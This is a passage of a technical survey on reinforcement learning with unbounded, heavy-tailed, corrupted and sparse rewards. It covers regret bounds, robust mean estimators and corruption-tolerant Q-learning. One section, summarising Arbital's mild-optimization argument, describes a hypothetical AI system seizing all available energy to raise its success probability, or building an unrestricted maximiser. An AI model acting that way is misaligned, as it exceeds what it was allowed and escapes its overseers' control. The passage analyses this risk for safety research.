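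van Nunen and Wessels (1978), in *A Note on Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, showed that Lippman's conditions imply the simpler ones above, for a slightly different weight under which every single update is a contraction. One of their examples is a queue whose operator can switch the server on or off, with a holding cost proportional to the number of customers n. They use the weight n + c. The constraint on c comes from an empty queue with the server off, where the next arrival raises n from 0 to 1, just as continuing does in the stopping problem. For a contraction factor of 0.99 with a discount of 0.9, their formula gives c = 10.

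A larger constant in the weight brings the contraction factor γκ closer to γ. In the stopping problem, using the weight n + 100 reduces γκ from 0.99 to 0.909, and the number of updates that guarantees an error below 0.01 in state 0 falls from 688 to 97. This bound is still loose, since ten updates are enough.

### Rewards with no lower limit

Suppose that stopping in state n gives a reward of r(n) = −2^n. The best policy is never to stop, which earns 0. The weight test still fails, with γκ at least 1.8, because the weight has to bound the size of every reward, including penalties that the best policy avoids.

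Economic models often have unbounded rewards. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2021) note in *Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform* that weighted norms work well when rewards are unbounded above, but that a suitable weight is generally hard to find when rewards are unbounded below. In a common example, a household chooses each year how much of its wealth to spend. If spending c gives a reward of −1/c, the reward falls without limit as c approaches zero. A household can spend almost nothing at any level of wealth, so no finite weight can bound all its possible rewards.

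Ma and colleagues avoid the difficulty by changing which quantity the algorithm computes. They define g(s,a) as the discounted expected value of the next state, leaving out today's reward. (The Q-values in Q-learning include today's reward, so Q = r + g.) The updated table is

$$(Sg)(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \big[\, r(s',a') + g(s',a') \,\big].$$

This method, the Q-transform, takes the maximum before the average, reversing the usual order. It requires an upper bound on the best reward available in each state, and a lower bound on the expected value of the next state's best reward, given the current state and action. Very low rewards are harmless if the agent can avoid them or if they are rare enough for the average to stay finite. In the stopping problem with penalties, the best available reward is always 0, so both conditions hold.

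They can also hold for the household. Suppose its income each year is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Spending exactly that income gives an average reward of −(2 + 2/3)/2 = −4/3. The household can always do at least this well from next year onwards, so at γ = 0.9 its g is at least −(4/3)(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −12 and at most 0. The ordinary value function, however, falls towards minus infinity as wealth shrinks. With wealth of 0.001, for example, today's reward is at best −1,000, and the value lies between −1,012 and −1,000.

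Since g is bounded, the ordinary contraction proof applies to S with its usual factor γ. Ma and colleagues prove that S has a unique bounded fixed point and that adding today's reward back and maximising recovers the true optimal values. Under standard continuity and compactness conditions, an optimal policy exists and is greedy for r + g. They then combine the transform with weights to handle rewards that are unbounded both above and below. The weight now has to cover only large positive rewards, but its growth factor must still be below 1/γ. The transform therefore doesn't solve the stopping problems with r(n) = 2^n or r(n) = 0.9^(−n) · n/(n+1), whose positive rewards grow too fast.

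### Learning when costs can grow

A planner who knows the rewards only needs a suitable weight to exist, but a learner may need to know what it is. Suppose an agent can replay the stopping problem many times but does not know r. After it has tried states 0 to 10, the best stop it has found is worth 3.49 from the start, but the reward at state 11 might be a million. If the agent knows that r(n) is never more than n, it can rule out all later states, because stopping at state n is worth at most 0.9^n · n, which decreases from n = 10 onward. Without knowing some limit of this kind, the agent can never show by exploring that it has found the best place to stop.

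Much of the research on learning with unbounded costs concerns queues, where the cost rises with the number of waiting customers. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes with Countably Infinite State Space* (Adler and Subramanian, 2023) studies a learner that knows the form of the system but not its parameters, such as the speeds of two servers. The algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which draws a set of parameters from the learner's current beliefs at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for them. The cost may grow like any fixed power of the queue length. Regret, averaged over the initial beliefs, grows at most like √T in the number of steps T, apart from logarithmic factors.

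This guarantee relies on the strong assumptions that only a limited number of customers can arrive in one step, that the algorithm can look up the best policy for any parameters it draws, and that every policy it might use keeps the queue stable under every set of parameters it considers possible. A finite system with the right connections between its states is automatically stable in this sense. But a queue with no maximum length can grow forever under a bad policy, and the expected time to recover can be infinite even after the agent switches to a better one.

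Unbounded costs partly help in this setting. Adler and Subramanian require the cost to exceed any given level in all but finitely many states, so a low-cost policy has to keep the queue short. They point out that if the agent instead earned a reward that rose towards a finite limit as the queue lengthened, the best policy would probably be unstable, making the queue as long as possible.

Q-learning with unbounded rewards has fewer guarantees. Zhan and Jin (2025), in *Learning-Based Cost-Aware Defense of Parallel Server Systems against Malicious Attacks*, report that most earlier results needed fairly stringent conditions, such as rapidly decaying discount factors. They study a game in which an attacker tries to send jobs to the longest queue and a defender can prevent this at a cost. A table with an entry for every combination of queue lengths would be infinite, so their version of Q-learning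 estimates values as a weighted sum of chosen functions of the queue lengths. They prove that it converges to an approximate equilibrium if the players' behaviour during training satisfies a drift condition, meaning that some measure of congestion falls on average whenever the queues are long. This condition is stricter than what planning requires, since the weights used in planning can grow by a few per cent per step. The learner needs it because it has to return from long queues to gather more data about short ones.

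Limiting the length of the queue bounds the rewards but does not make the standard guarantees useful. Many regret bounds depend on the diameter of the MDP, which is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) notes that, even for a simple queue with a finite buffer, the diameter grows exponentially with the number of states. If departures are twice as likely as arrivals, each extra place in the buffer roughly doubles the expected time for an empty queue to fill. A good policy rarely visits the states that make the diameter so large, so a bound that uses the structure of the queue can be much tighter.

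### Unbounded utility in an unknown environment

All these repairs limit how fast rewards can grow. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that no such limit exists for an agent with very broad uncertainty about its environment. In the paper, the agent alternates forever between acting and receiving a perception, and a utility function assigns a number to the whole sequence of perceptions. Discounted return is one such function if the perceptions include the rewards.

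The theorem has three main premises. The first is that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. The second is that utility is unbounded above in a computable way: for any number, however large, a program can confirm from the beginning of some sequence of perceptions that its utility will exceed that number. The third is that the agent gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and that these probabilities do not shrink too fast, in the sense that a positive lower bound on each can be computed from the program. Halving the probability with each program in a numbered list would satisfy this, and so would Solomonoff-style priors, which favour short programs.

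The proof relies on environments whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs, ignoring programs that never finish. B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. The program that outputs B(n) can be converted into an environment that ignores the agent's actions and delivers perceptions with a utility of at least B(n). Because this conversion is computable, the environment's probability is at least 1/q(n) for some computable function q. Since B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often, infinitely many environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum cannot converge.

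The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is always undefined, because the sum has infinitely many large terms of each sign. More evidence doesn't help, since de Blanc builds the environments to agree with everything the agent has seen, so that evidence never makes them less likely. Discounting doesn't help either if the next reward can be arbitrarily large. De Blanc's earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proved a simpler version in which the agent chooses an input and receives one number from the environment. For such an agent, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge exactly when the function is bounded.

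De Blanc mentions several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Utility could depend on something other than perceptions, in which case the theorem does not apply. The utility function could be uncomputable. For instance, if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but its expectation is finite. The agent could also consider fewer environments. De Blanc suggests that the simplest approach may be to bound the utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges whatever the agent believes.

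In the standard form of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, expected utility is finite because rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to other utility functions, but they require these functions to be continuous, which also makes them bounded when each step has finitely many possible actions and perceptions. A bound alone would keep expected utility finite but would not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In their example of an agent that can wait endlessly, there is no best time to act even though utility always stays below 1.

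### Should utility be bounded?

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) gives an argument for a bound that does not involve computable environments. It considers an endless list of prizes, each worse than a coin flip between prize 0 and the next prize on the list. A lottery awards prize 0 with probability 1/2, prize 1 with probability 1/4, prize 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. Replacing each prize with the coin flip that is better than it improves every part of the lottery but leaves the overall probability of each prize unchanged, so the lottery is better than itself. To avoid this contradiction, an agent must give up either the unbounded list or the principle that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, at least for lotteries with infinitely many parts.

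*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines a related argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, in which an agent accepts a series of individually attractive bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed until it first lands tails. On the first bet, the agent loses 1 unit of utility if the first tails comes on toss 1 and wins 3 if it comes on toss 2. On the second, the agent loses 4 if it comes on toss 2 and wins 12 if it comes on toss 3. Each later bet has four times the stakes of the one before. Every bet has a positive expected value, because the win is three times the loss and half as likely. But an agent that takes all of them loses 1 if the first tails comes on toss 1 or 2, 4 if on toss 3, 16 if on toss 4, and so on. The stakes could not keep growing if utility were bounded.

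Commenters on both essays reply that unbounded utility is harmless if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. If utility equals the number of planets, and the probability of exactly n planets is 2^(−n), utility is unbounded but its expectation is 2. The two sides then disagree about whether an agent should hold such beliefs. A prior that favours short programs does not make extreme outcomes unlikely enough, because a short program can describe an enormous number. Critics of the reply find it strange for a prior to penalise outcomes just for being large. The reply is mathematically sound, but it makes the agent's beliefs depend on its utility function.

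Bounding utility also changes which gambles the agent accepts. If the utility of n units of some good is n/(n+1), more is still better, but the agent prefers a guaranteed 1,000 units to a 99.9% chance of a million. One commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* raises the "Egyptology objection" for an agent that doesn't know how close it already is to the bound. If the bound applies to all the good in history, the right choice today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

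Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, argues that a bound on utility would not be enough to keep a powerful AI system from taking extreme steps, though some researchers hoped it would make them less likely. Its example is a system whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a second car adds no utility, but a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success still has higher expected utility than one with a 0.999 probability. If using more energy always raises the probability slightly, the system's best plan is to use all the energy it can obtain.

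Bounding the reward makes risky plans less appealing. A system with unbounded reward that values every pink car equally would give up one certain car for a 1% chance of a trillion. A bounded system that already has a 0.999 probability of success would switch to a drastic plan only if that plan were even more reliable. A bound therefore helps least with systems capable enough to carry out drastic plans with almost no risk of failure.

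Setting a target for expected utility does not fully solve this either. A system that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 could choose a modest plan, but it could also choose an extreme one or build another system that maximises utility. Arbital describes Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" as more promising. It aims for a random outcome from, say, the top 1% of those that could follow from doing nothing. But if good long-term outcomes are very unlikely without intervention, the quantilizer will probably miss them too.

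## Regret guarantees, heavy-tailed rewards and corrupted rewards

An agent that learns from experience has to estimate the average reward of each action, and it needs more samples when the possible rewards cover a wider range. It loses reward while it collects those samples, so the range also affects regret.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples. If n independent rewards have mean μ and all lie in an interval of width R, their average μ̂ satisfies

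$$P\big(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2nt^2}{R^2}\Big).$$

To estimate the mean within 0.1 with 95% confidence, we set t = 0.1 and the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives n = R² ln(40)/0.02. The number of samples grows with the square of the range, from 185 for a range of 1 to about 1.84 million for a range of 100.

The proof of the inequality bounds the average of an exponential. For any positive λ, Markov's inequality shows that the rewards exceed their mean by t or more, on average, with probability at most

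$$e^{-\lambda n t}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda (X-\mu)}\Big)^n.$$

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expectation in brackets by exp(λ²R²/8) for any reward X in an interval of width R. Choosing λ = 4t/R² then gives exp(−2nt²/R²), and the factor of 2 covers errors in the other direction. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) explains that sub-Gaussian rewards satisfy the same bound with a variance factor v in place of R²/4, so the rewards themselves need not be bounded. If the upper tail of the reward is heavy, the expectation is infinite for every positive λ, and the argument fails at its first step.

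### Optimism and UCRL2

Algorithms with regret guarantees often use these error bounds to decide what to explore. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) does this with UCRL2, an algorithm for undiscounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1. The paper defines regret after T steps as T times the best gain (average reward per step), minus the reward the agent has collected. In the two-state machine, an operator who always runs at full speed has a regret of about 0.13 per day, which is the best gain of 0.8 minus the operator's average reward of 2/3.

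UCRL2 divides its run into episodes. At the start of each one, it computes the average reward and the transition frequencies for every state-action pair and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. For a pair with N visits by step t, the reward interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{7\ln(2SAt/\delta)}{2N}}$$

in each direction, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. Many different MDPs fit inside these intervals. UCRL2 finds one with nearly the highest achievable gain and follows a good policy for it until the number of visits to some pair has doubled.

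This approach is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the optimistic model is right, the policy is close to optimal. If the policy earns less than the model predicts, the agent has been visiting state-action pairs with wide confidence intervals, and the new data narrows them.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

Here D is the diameter, the longest expected trip between any two states by the quickest route. It is 2 for the machine, because running it at full speed, the quickest way to break it, takes two days on average. Regret grows roughly as √T, so regret per step falls roughly as 1/√T. But the constants are so large that, with δ = 0.05, the bound for the machine stays above 0.8T, the most any operator could lose, for almost a million days.

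Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) on some MDP. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their upper bound is larger by a factor of √(DS). *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) closed this gap up to logarithmic factors with confidence intervals that use the observed variance.

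If the rewards lie between r_min and r_max instead of 0 and 1, the UCRL2 regret bound is multiplied by r_max − r_min. The range enters the proof through the interval around each average reward, which depends on the noise, and through the reward lost when the agent misjudges a transition and ends up in a worse state. The agent can reach a better state in D steps on average, so this loss is at most about D times the range of the *expected* rewards. Heavy-tailed noise affects only the reward intervals.

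### Why the ordinary average is not enough

Theorists who study heavy-tailed rewards usually assume a finite moment of order 1+ε, for some ε above 0 and at most 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|X-\mu|^{1+\varepsilon} \le v.$$

With ε = 1, the condition is that the variance is at most v. If the probability that a reward exceeds x falls as 1/x^1.5, the variance is infinite, but the condition still holds for any ε below 0.5.

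For such rewards, Bubeck and colleagues prove that the average of n samples exceeds the mean by at most

$$\Big(\frac{3v}{\delta\, n^{\varepsilon}}\Big)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The interval from Hoeffding's inequality depends on ln(1/δ), but this one depends on a power of 1/δ, so high confidence is very expensive. Only a constant factor separates the bound from the best possible. Bubeck and colleagues show this with a reward that is almost always 0 and occasionally enormous, because a single large reward can ruin the average.

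The confidence intervals of an algorithm like UCRL2 have to hold at every step of a long run, so the failure probability it allows at step t must shrink like a power of 1/t. Suppose this probability is 1/t², and the agent takes the same action for its first 10,000 steps, with a reward variance of 1. The valid interval for the ordinary average then extends 173 above the estimate. If the rewards lay between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.03. More data doesn't help, because the interval for the ordinary average grows with t even if the agent samples only this action.

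Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, conclude that UCRL2 with valid confidence intervals for the ordinary average ends up exploring at random. The intervals become much wider than the differences between expected rewards, so the optimistic estimates no longer reflect which actions are good. This version did so badly when they ran it that they left it out of their results.

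Keeping the narrow intervals for bounded rewards causes the opposite problem. Suppose one action gives 1,000 with probability 1/500 and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 2, while another always gives 1. If the agent tries the first action 100 times, there is an 82% chance that it sees only zeros. With narrow intervals, it may then settle on the second action and never find out that the first is better.

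### Truncated means and medians of means

Robust estimators are less sensitive to extreme samples, which allows much narrower intervals that are still valid. The truncated mean replaces very large rewards with 0 before averaging. It requires a bound u on the raw moment E|X|^(1+ε), which measures distance from 0 instead of from the mean. The t-th reward counts only if its size is at most

$$B_t = \Big(\frac{u\,t}{\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}.$$

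With u = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.47 for the first reward, 4.7 for the hundredth and 47 for the ten-thousandth.

Truncation introduces a bias, because it removes part of the true mean. With a limit of B, the missing part is at most u/B^ε, so a higher limit reduces the bias. A higher limit also lets more noise through, but the remaining rewards are bounded, so a standard inequality for bounded variables applies. The limit B_t keeps the two errors at about the same size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error in either direction is at most

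$$4\,u^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}\Big(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}.$$

The failure probability is back inside a logarithm. With ε = 1, the error falls as 1/√n, as it does for bounded rewards.

Because the limit is centred on 0, adding 1,000 to every reward raises u to at least a million and makes the interval about a thousand times wider, even though the best action stays the same.

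The median of means avoids this problem. It splits the samples into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. For example, if the blocks are (1, 0, 2), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 300, 0), their averages are 1, 1 and 100, so the estimate is 1, whereas the ordinary average is 34.

If the blocks are large enough, each block's average has at most a one-in-four chance of being too high by more than a given margin. The median of k block averages can be too high by more than that margin only if at least half of them are, which has probability at most exp(−k/8). So about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks are enough to keep this probability below δ, which is 37 blocks for δ = 0.01. The interval's width depends on v, the moment around the mean, so it stays the same if all rewards shift by the same amount. The value of v is needed to compute the interval but not the estimate.

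Bubeck and colleagues also consider a third estimator, Olivier Catoni's, which has better constants but requires a known finite bound on the variance. The table gives the number of samples that guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

| What the agent knows about the reward | Estimator | 95% confidence | Failure probability of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of 1 | Ordinary average | 185 | 726 |
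| Range of 100 | Ordinary average | 1.84 million | 7.25 million |
| Variance at most 1, no bound | Ordinary average | 2,000 | 100 million |
| Variance at most 1, no bound | Catoni's | 1,476 | 5,804 |

The robust estimator saves few samples at 95% confidence, but when the allowed failure probability is one in a million, it needs about 17,000 times fewer samples than the ordinary average. Its guarantee can also require fewer samples than one based on a wide range. For example, an agent needs far fewer samples if it can assume a variance of at most 1 than if it can assume only a range of 100.

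With these estimators, an optimistic bandit algorithm has regret of order ln(n)/Δ for each inferior option whose mean is Δ below the best, where n is now the number of rounds. This is the same order as for bounded rewards, though the rewards here need only finite variance. If the variance is infinite, 1/Δ becomes 1/Δ^(1/ε), and Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. For a gap of 0.1, the factor rises from 10 with finite variance to 100 with ε = 0.5 and 10,000 with ε = 0.25.

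### Regret in an MDP with heavy-tailed rewards

Zhuang and Sui use the same estimators in UCRL2 to get an algorithm called Heavy-UCRL2. It estimates each average reward robustly and uses the matching interval, but it handles transitions exactly as before. Its regret is at most of order

$$DS\sqrt{AT} + (SAT)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)},$$

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the reward scale. The first term is the cost of learning the transitions, and the range of expected rewards still multiplies it. The second is the cost of learning the rewards. With finite variance the second term is √(SAT), which is no larger than the first, so the bound has the same order as for bounded rewards.

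When ε is below 1, the second term grows faster than √T and eventually dominates. For ε = 0.5 it grows as T^(2/3) and, ignoring constants and logarithms, overtakes the first term after D⁶S²/A steps. This is 128 steps for the two-state machine, but 2.5 billion for a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10. By these bounds, the transitions can therefore remain the main difficulty in a large problem for a very long time.

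Zhuang and Sui also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order

$$(SA)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}\,T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

in the worst case. The proof adapts a bandit problem from Bubeck and colleagues in which every reward is either 0 or one large amount. With ε = 0.5 and a gap of 0.05, for example, the large amount is 100. The best option gives it with probability 0.001 and the others with probability 0.0005, so the means are 0.1 and 0.05. An agent has to try each option thousands of times to tell them apart, because almost every reward is 0. This resembles learning from sparse rewards.

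Truncation delays learning further in this example. With u = 1 and δ = 0.01, the truncated mean counts each reward of 100 as 0 until the 4,606th try. The interval is wide enough to allow for this, so the guarantee still holds. But an agent that truncated its rewards without widening its intervals could dismiss the best option.

The lower bound has the same dependence on T as the bound for Heavy-UCRL2 but a weaker dependence on S and A. Heavy-Q-Learning, a second algorithm from Zhuang and Sui, matches the lower bound in T, S and A, but not in H, the number of steps in an episode. It sets very large rewards to 0 before each Q-learning update and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. A median of means would not suit Q-learning, because the algorithm would have to revisit its whole history at every step. Unlike Heavy-UCRL2, Heavy-Q-Learning needs to know the highest expected reward in advance,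 which it uses to set optimistic initial values.

Zhuang and Sui tested both robust algorithms on two small MDPs with noise of infinite variance and averaged the results over 30 runs. Ordinary Q-learning and a posterior-sampling algorithm designed for light-tailed noise collected more reward at first but settled on worse policies. The robust algorithms explored for longer and found better policies.

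These results support the use of robust estimators but provide little evidence about the regret bound. Zhuang and Sui set ε to 0.05. The bound then grows roughly as T^0.95, so halving the guaranteed regret per step would take about two million times as many steps. They also multiplied the confidence intervals by a factor between 0.01 and 1, chosen by search. This is common practice, but the theorem does not cover the narrowed intervals.

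They then applied the idea to deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, on a task where a car has to build momentum to climb a hill. The clipping limit on rewards rose with the number of visits to similar states. Over 24 runs with heavy-tailed noise, this method quickly reached a nearly optimal policy, while the versions with a fixed clipping range or no clipping got stuck in worse ones.

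Both algorithms need ε and a bound on the moment in advance. A wrong value can make the intervals too narrow, which removes the guarantee. For finite variance, *Quantile of Means* (2026) weakens this requirement with an algorithm that explores using an ensemble of estimates instead of bonuses. It covers nonnegative losses (rewards with the sign reversed) whose variance is finite but unknown, provided that the expected total loss in an episode is at most H under every policy. The regret bound is the same as for bounded losses up to constants, except that the bound for bounded losses can also shrink when the best policy has a small expected loss. The proof of that part needs a limit on each loss, so it does not apply to unbounded losses.

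### Problems too large for a table

The bounds above grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for very large problems. A linear MDP instead describes each state-action pair by d numerical features and assumes that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of them. For heavy-tailed rewards in this setting, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that regret over K episodes of H steps is at most of order

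$$dH\,K^{1/(1+\varepsilon)} + d\sqrt{H^3K},$$

apart from logarithms. They also prove a lower bound of the same order. As in the tabular case, the first term comes from the rewards and the second from the transitions. With ε = 0.5, the reward term takes over after about H³ episodes, or 8,000 episodes of 20 steps.

Their algorithm estimates rewards by a form of Huber regression. Ordinary regression penalises the square of each error x, but the Huber loss does so only up to a threshold τ:

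$$\ell_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/2 & \text{if } |x| \le \tau,\\ \tau|x| - \tau^2/2 & \text{if } |x| > \tau. \end{cases}$$

An error beyond the threshold has no more effect on the estimate than an error at the threshold. With τ = 2, an error of 300 has the same effect as an error of 2, whereas in ordinary regression it would have 150 times the effect. The algorithm adjusts the threshold for each observation. When the variance may be infinite, it also raises the threshold as data accumulates, which reduces bias.

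Huang and colleagues prefer this method to truncation because it depends on how far rewards spread around their mean. A reward that is always 5 has no noise, but its raw moment is still large, so a truncated mean still has a wide confidence interval. Both leading terms in their more detailed bound depend on how random the rewards and transitions are, and vanish if nothing is random. To get these results, they assume that ε is known, that total expected reward is bounded, and that the size of the noise is also a linear function of the features.

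More recent work on bandits qualifies the claim that this rate is optimal. Huang and colleagues compare their linear bandit algorithm with an earlier lower bound of order d·T^(1/(1+ε)). *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) achieves lower regret when ε is below 1 and the noise moment has a constant bound. For ε = 0.5, the factor d becomes d^0.83, and a new lower bound shows that it cannot fall below d^0.67. With d = 100 features, d^0.83 is about 46 and d^0.67 is about 22. The dependence on T is unchanged. The lower bound for linear MDPs builds on the earlier bandit construction, so its dependence on d may need a similar qualification.

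### When some of the rewards are false

Heavy-tailed rewards can be extreme, but they are genuine samples from the distribution whose mean the agent is trying to estimate. Corrupted rewards are false readings, for example from a faulty sensor or someone tampering with the feedback. An ordinary average gives both the same weight.

Maity and Mitra, whose theorem says that Q-learning converges to the optimum of the corrupted reward, give an example of how bad that optimum can be. From the starting state, the agent can go left for a reward of d or right for a reward of −d. Both actions have equally good prospects afterwards, so left is better by 2d. With a small probability ε (from here on, ε is the corrupted fraction), an adversary replaces the reward for left with −C and the reward for right with C, where

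$$C = \frac{(2-\varepsilon)d + \kappa}{\varepsilon}$$

and κ is any positive number the adversary chooses.

With d = 1, κ = 1 and 1% of rewards corrupted, C is 299. The mean observed reward for left is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 299 = −2, although the true mean is 1. The mean for right becomes 2 instead of −1. Q-learning still converges, as the theorem guarantees, but its values are wrong by 3 for both actions and right looks better than left. The adversary can make the error arbitrarily large by increasing κ. If only 0.5% of rewards are corrupted, the adversary can cause the same error by using 599 instead of 299.

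If the agent knew that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, it could treat the reward of −299 as −1, and the mean reward for left would be 0.98. Maity and Mitra point out that such a simple rule may fail if genuine rewards have no upper limit, because an extreme reward could be real.

Their robust version of Q-learning keeps every past reward for each state-action pair and estimates its mean with a trimmed mean by Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson. The estimator splits the M rewards for a pair into two halves. It sorts the first half and finds a low and a high cutoff, each leaving out a fraction

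$$\zeta = 8\varepsilon + \frac{24\ln(4/\delta)}{M}$$

of the rewards at its end. It then averages the second half, moving any reward outside the cutoffs to the nearest one. With 1% corruption, 10,000 rewards and δ = 0.05, the cutoffs are at about the 9th and 91st percentiles. In the example, false readings make up only about the lowest 1% of the rewards for left, so both cutoffs equal 1 and the estimate is exactly right.

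The guarantee for the trimmed mean holds with high probability, not with certainty, and a rare bad estimate could still put a huge number into the table. The algorithm therefore also caps each estimate. The cap starts at twice the known reward bound r̄ and later shrinks towards a value slightly above r̄ if ε is small. If fewer than 1/16 of the rewards are corrupted, the largest error in the table after T iterations is, with high probability, at most of order

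$$\frac{\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\bar r\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma},$$

apart from logarithms and a smaller term for the initial error. Without corruption, the first term matches the usual rate for Q-learning. The second does not depend on how large the false rewards are, but more data does not reduce it. Because of the square root, making it ten times smaller requires a hundred times less corruption.

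The same algorithm works for unbounded rewards with finite variance if r̄ bounds both the expected rewards and their standard deviation. Handling heavy-tailed rewards of this kind therefore requires almost nothing extra.

### Why some error remains

A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose 1% of the observed rewards are 10 and the rest are 0. The true reward might always be 0, with every 10 being false. Or the true reward might be 10 with probability 1/99 and 0 otherwise, with the 1% of false readings all being 0. The observations have the same distribution in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart however much data it collects. But the true mean is 0 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second. The true variance in the second case is about 1, so the difference in means is about √ε standard deviations, where ε = 0.01 is the fraction of false readings.

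If the agent receives this reward at every step, the uncertainty in its value is multiplied by 1/(1−γ). Maity and Mitra (2026) prove a general lower bound of this form in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*. With any algorithm, the agent's error can be at least of order σ√ε/(1−γ) with probability at least one quarter, where σ bounds the standard deviation of the true rewards.

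The lower bound is zero if true rewards contain no noise. Every genuine reading for a state-action pair is then the same number, so the median recovers it exactly once most readings are genuine, even with 40% corruption. The remaining error comes from noise and corruption together, because noise makes some false readings plausible.

The 2026 paper also drops the earlier algorithm's assumption that it receives a fresh sample for every state-action pair at every iteration, since a real agent visits one pair at a time. The new version ignores all rewards during an initial period, until it has probably visited every pair often enough. After that it uses the trimmed mean and replaces any estimate above a shrinking limit with 0. Its corruption error is of order √ε/(λ_min(1−γ)), where λ_min is the long-run fraction of steps the agent spends on its least-visited pair. If the agent visits 4,000 pairs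 equally often, λ_min is 1/4,000, which makes the bound 4,000 times as large as it would be without λ_min.

Another variant works without a known bound on the rewards. It uses a limit that grows as a power of time, so it eventually exceeds the unknown bound. The rate is almost the same, but the agent still needs λ_min and an upper bound on the corrupted fraction.

The lower bound does not contain λ_min, so it was unclear whether rarely visited pairs necessarily increase the error from corruption. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) shows that they need not. Its algorithm keeps the table fixed while it collects a batch, then computes robust estimates from the whole batch and updates every entry once. For a million steps and γ = 0.9, it makes only 277 updates. Each is much less noisy than an update from a single sample, and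 the corruption error falls to order σ√ε/(1−γ), which matches the lower bound.

The batching algorithm can also handle false readings of the next state. These contribute an error proportional to ε instead of √ε, although with a larger factor of 1/(1−γ)². The error is linear in ε because the algorithm's own value estimates, unlike rewards with only a finite variance, always lie between −B and B for some known B. Corrupting 1% of them can therefore move their average by at most 2% of B.

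Maity and Mitra tested the algorithm on a simulated grid world with 100 states and 40 actions. They replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the rewards with −1,000,000 and corrupted the same share of next states. Ordinary Q-learning had very large errors, whereas the new algorithm's estimates stayed close to the correct values. The test measured errors in value, not the quality of the policy. This attack lowers the average reward of every action by nearly the same amount, so in the long run it would barely change which action looks best. The left-right example is a harder test of a policy because the adversary pushes the rewards of the two actions in opposite directions.

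The batching result also assumes that corruption occurs at random times, so the adversary chooses the false values but not when they appear. An adversary who could choose the times might use the whole budget on a few rarely visited pairs. Even with 4,000 equally visited pairs, a budget of 1% of all steps would be enough to falsify every reward for 40 of them. No estimator can recover a mean from readings that are all false. A meter that always counts faulty parts as good causes the same problem, and a trimmed mean would not discard its readings because they would be consistent.

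## Sparse rewards

A sparse reward can meet all of the limit theorems' conditions on size and noise, so the theorems still hold, but learning can take too long to be practical. How long it takes depends largely on how the agent explores.

### A lock with twenty steps

In a combination lock with 20 steps, the agent chooses between two actions at each step. The right action moves it to the next step, and the wrong one ends the episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it gets all 20 steps right and 0 otherwise. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a lock of this kind to show that exploration is harder in an MDP than in a bandit.

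Given the lock's transitions and rewards, a planner can solve it with 20 updates of value iteration. An agent that acts at random opens it with probability 1/2^20 per episode, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. Even after that many episodes, there is a 37% chance that every reward it has received was zero.

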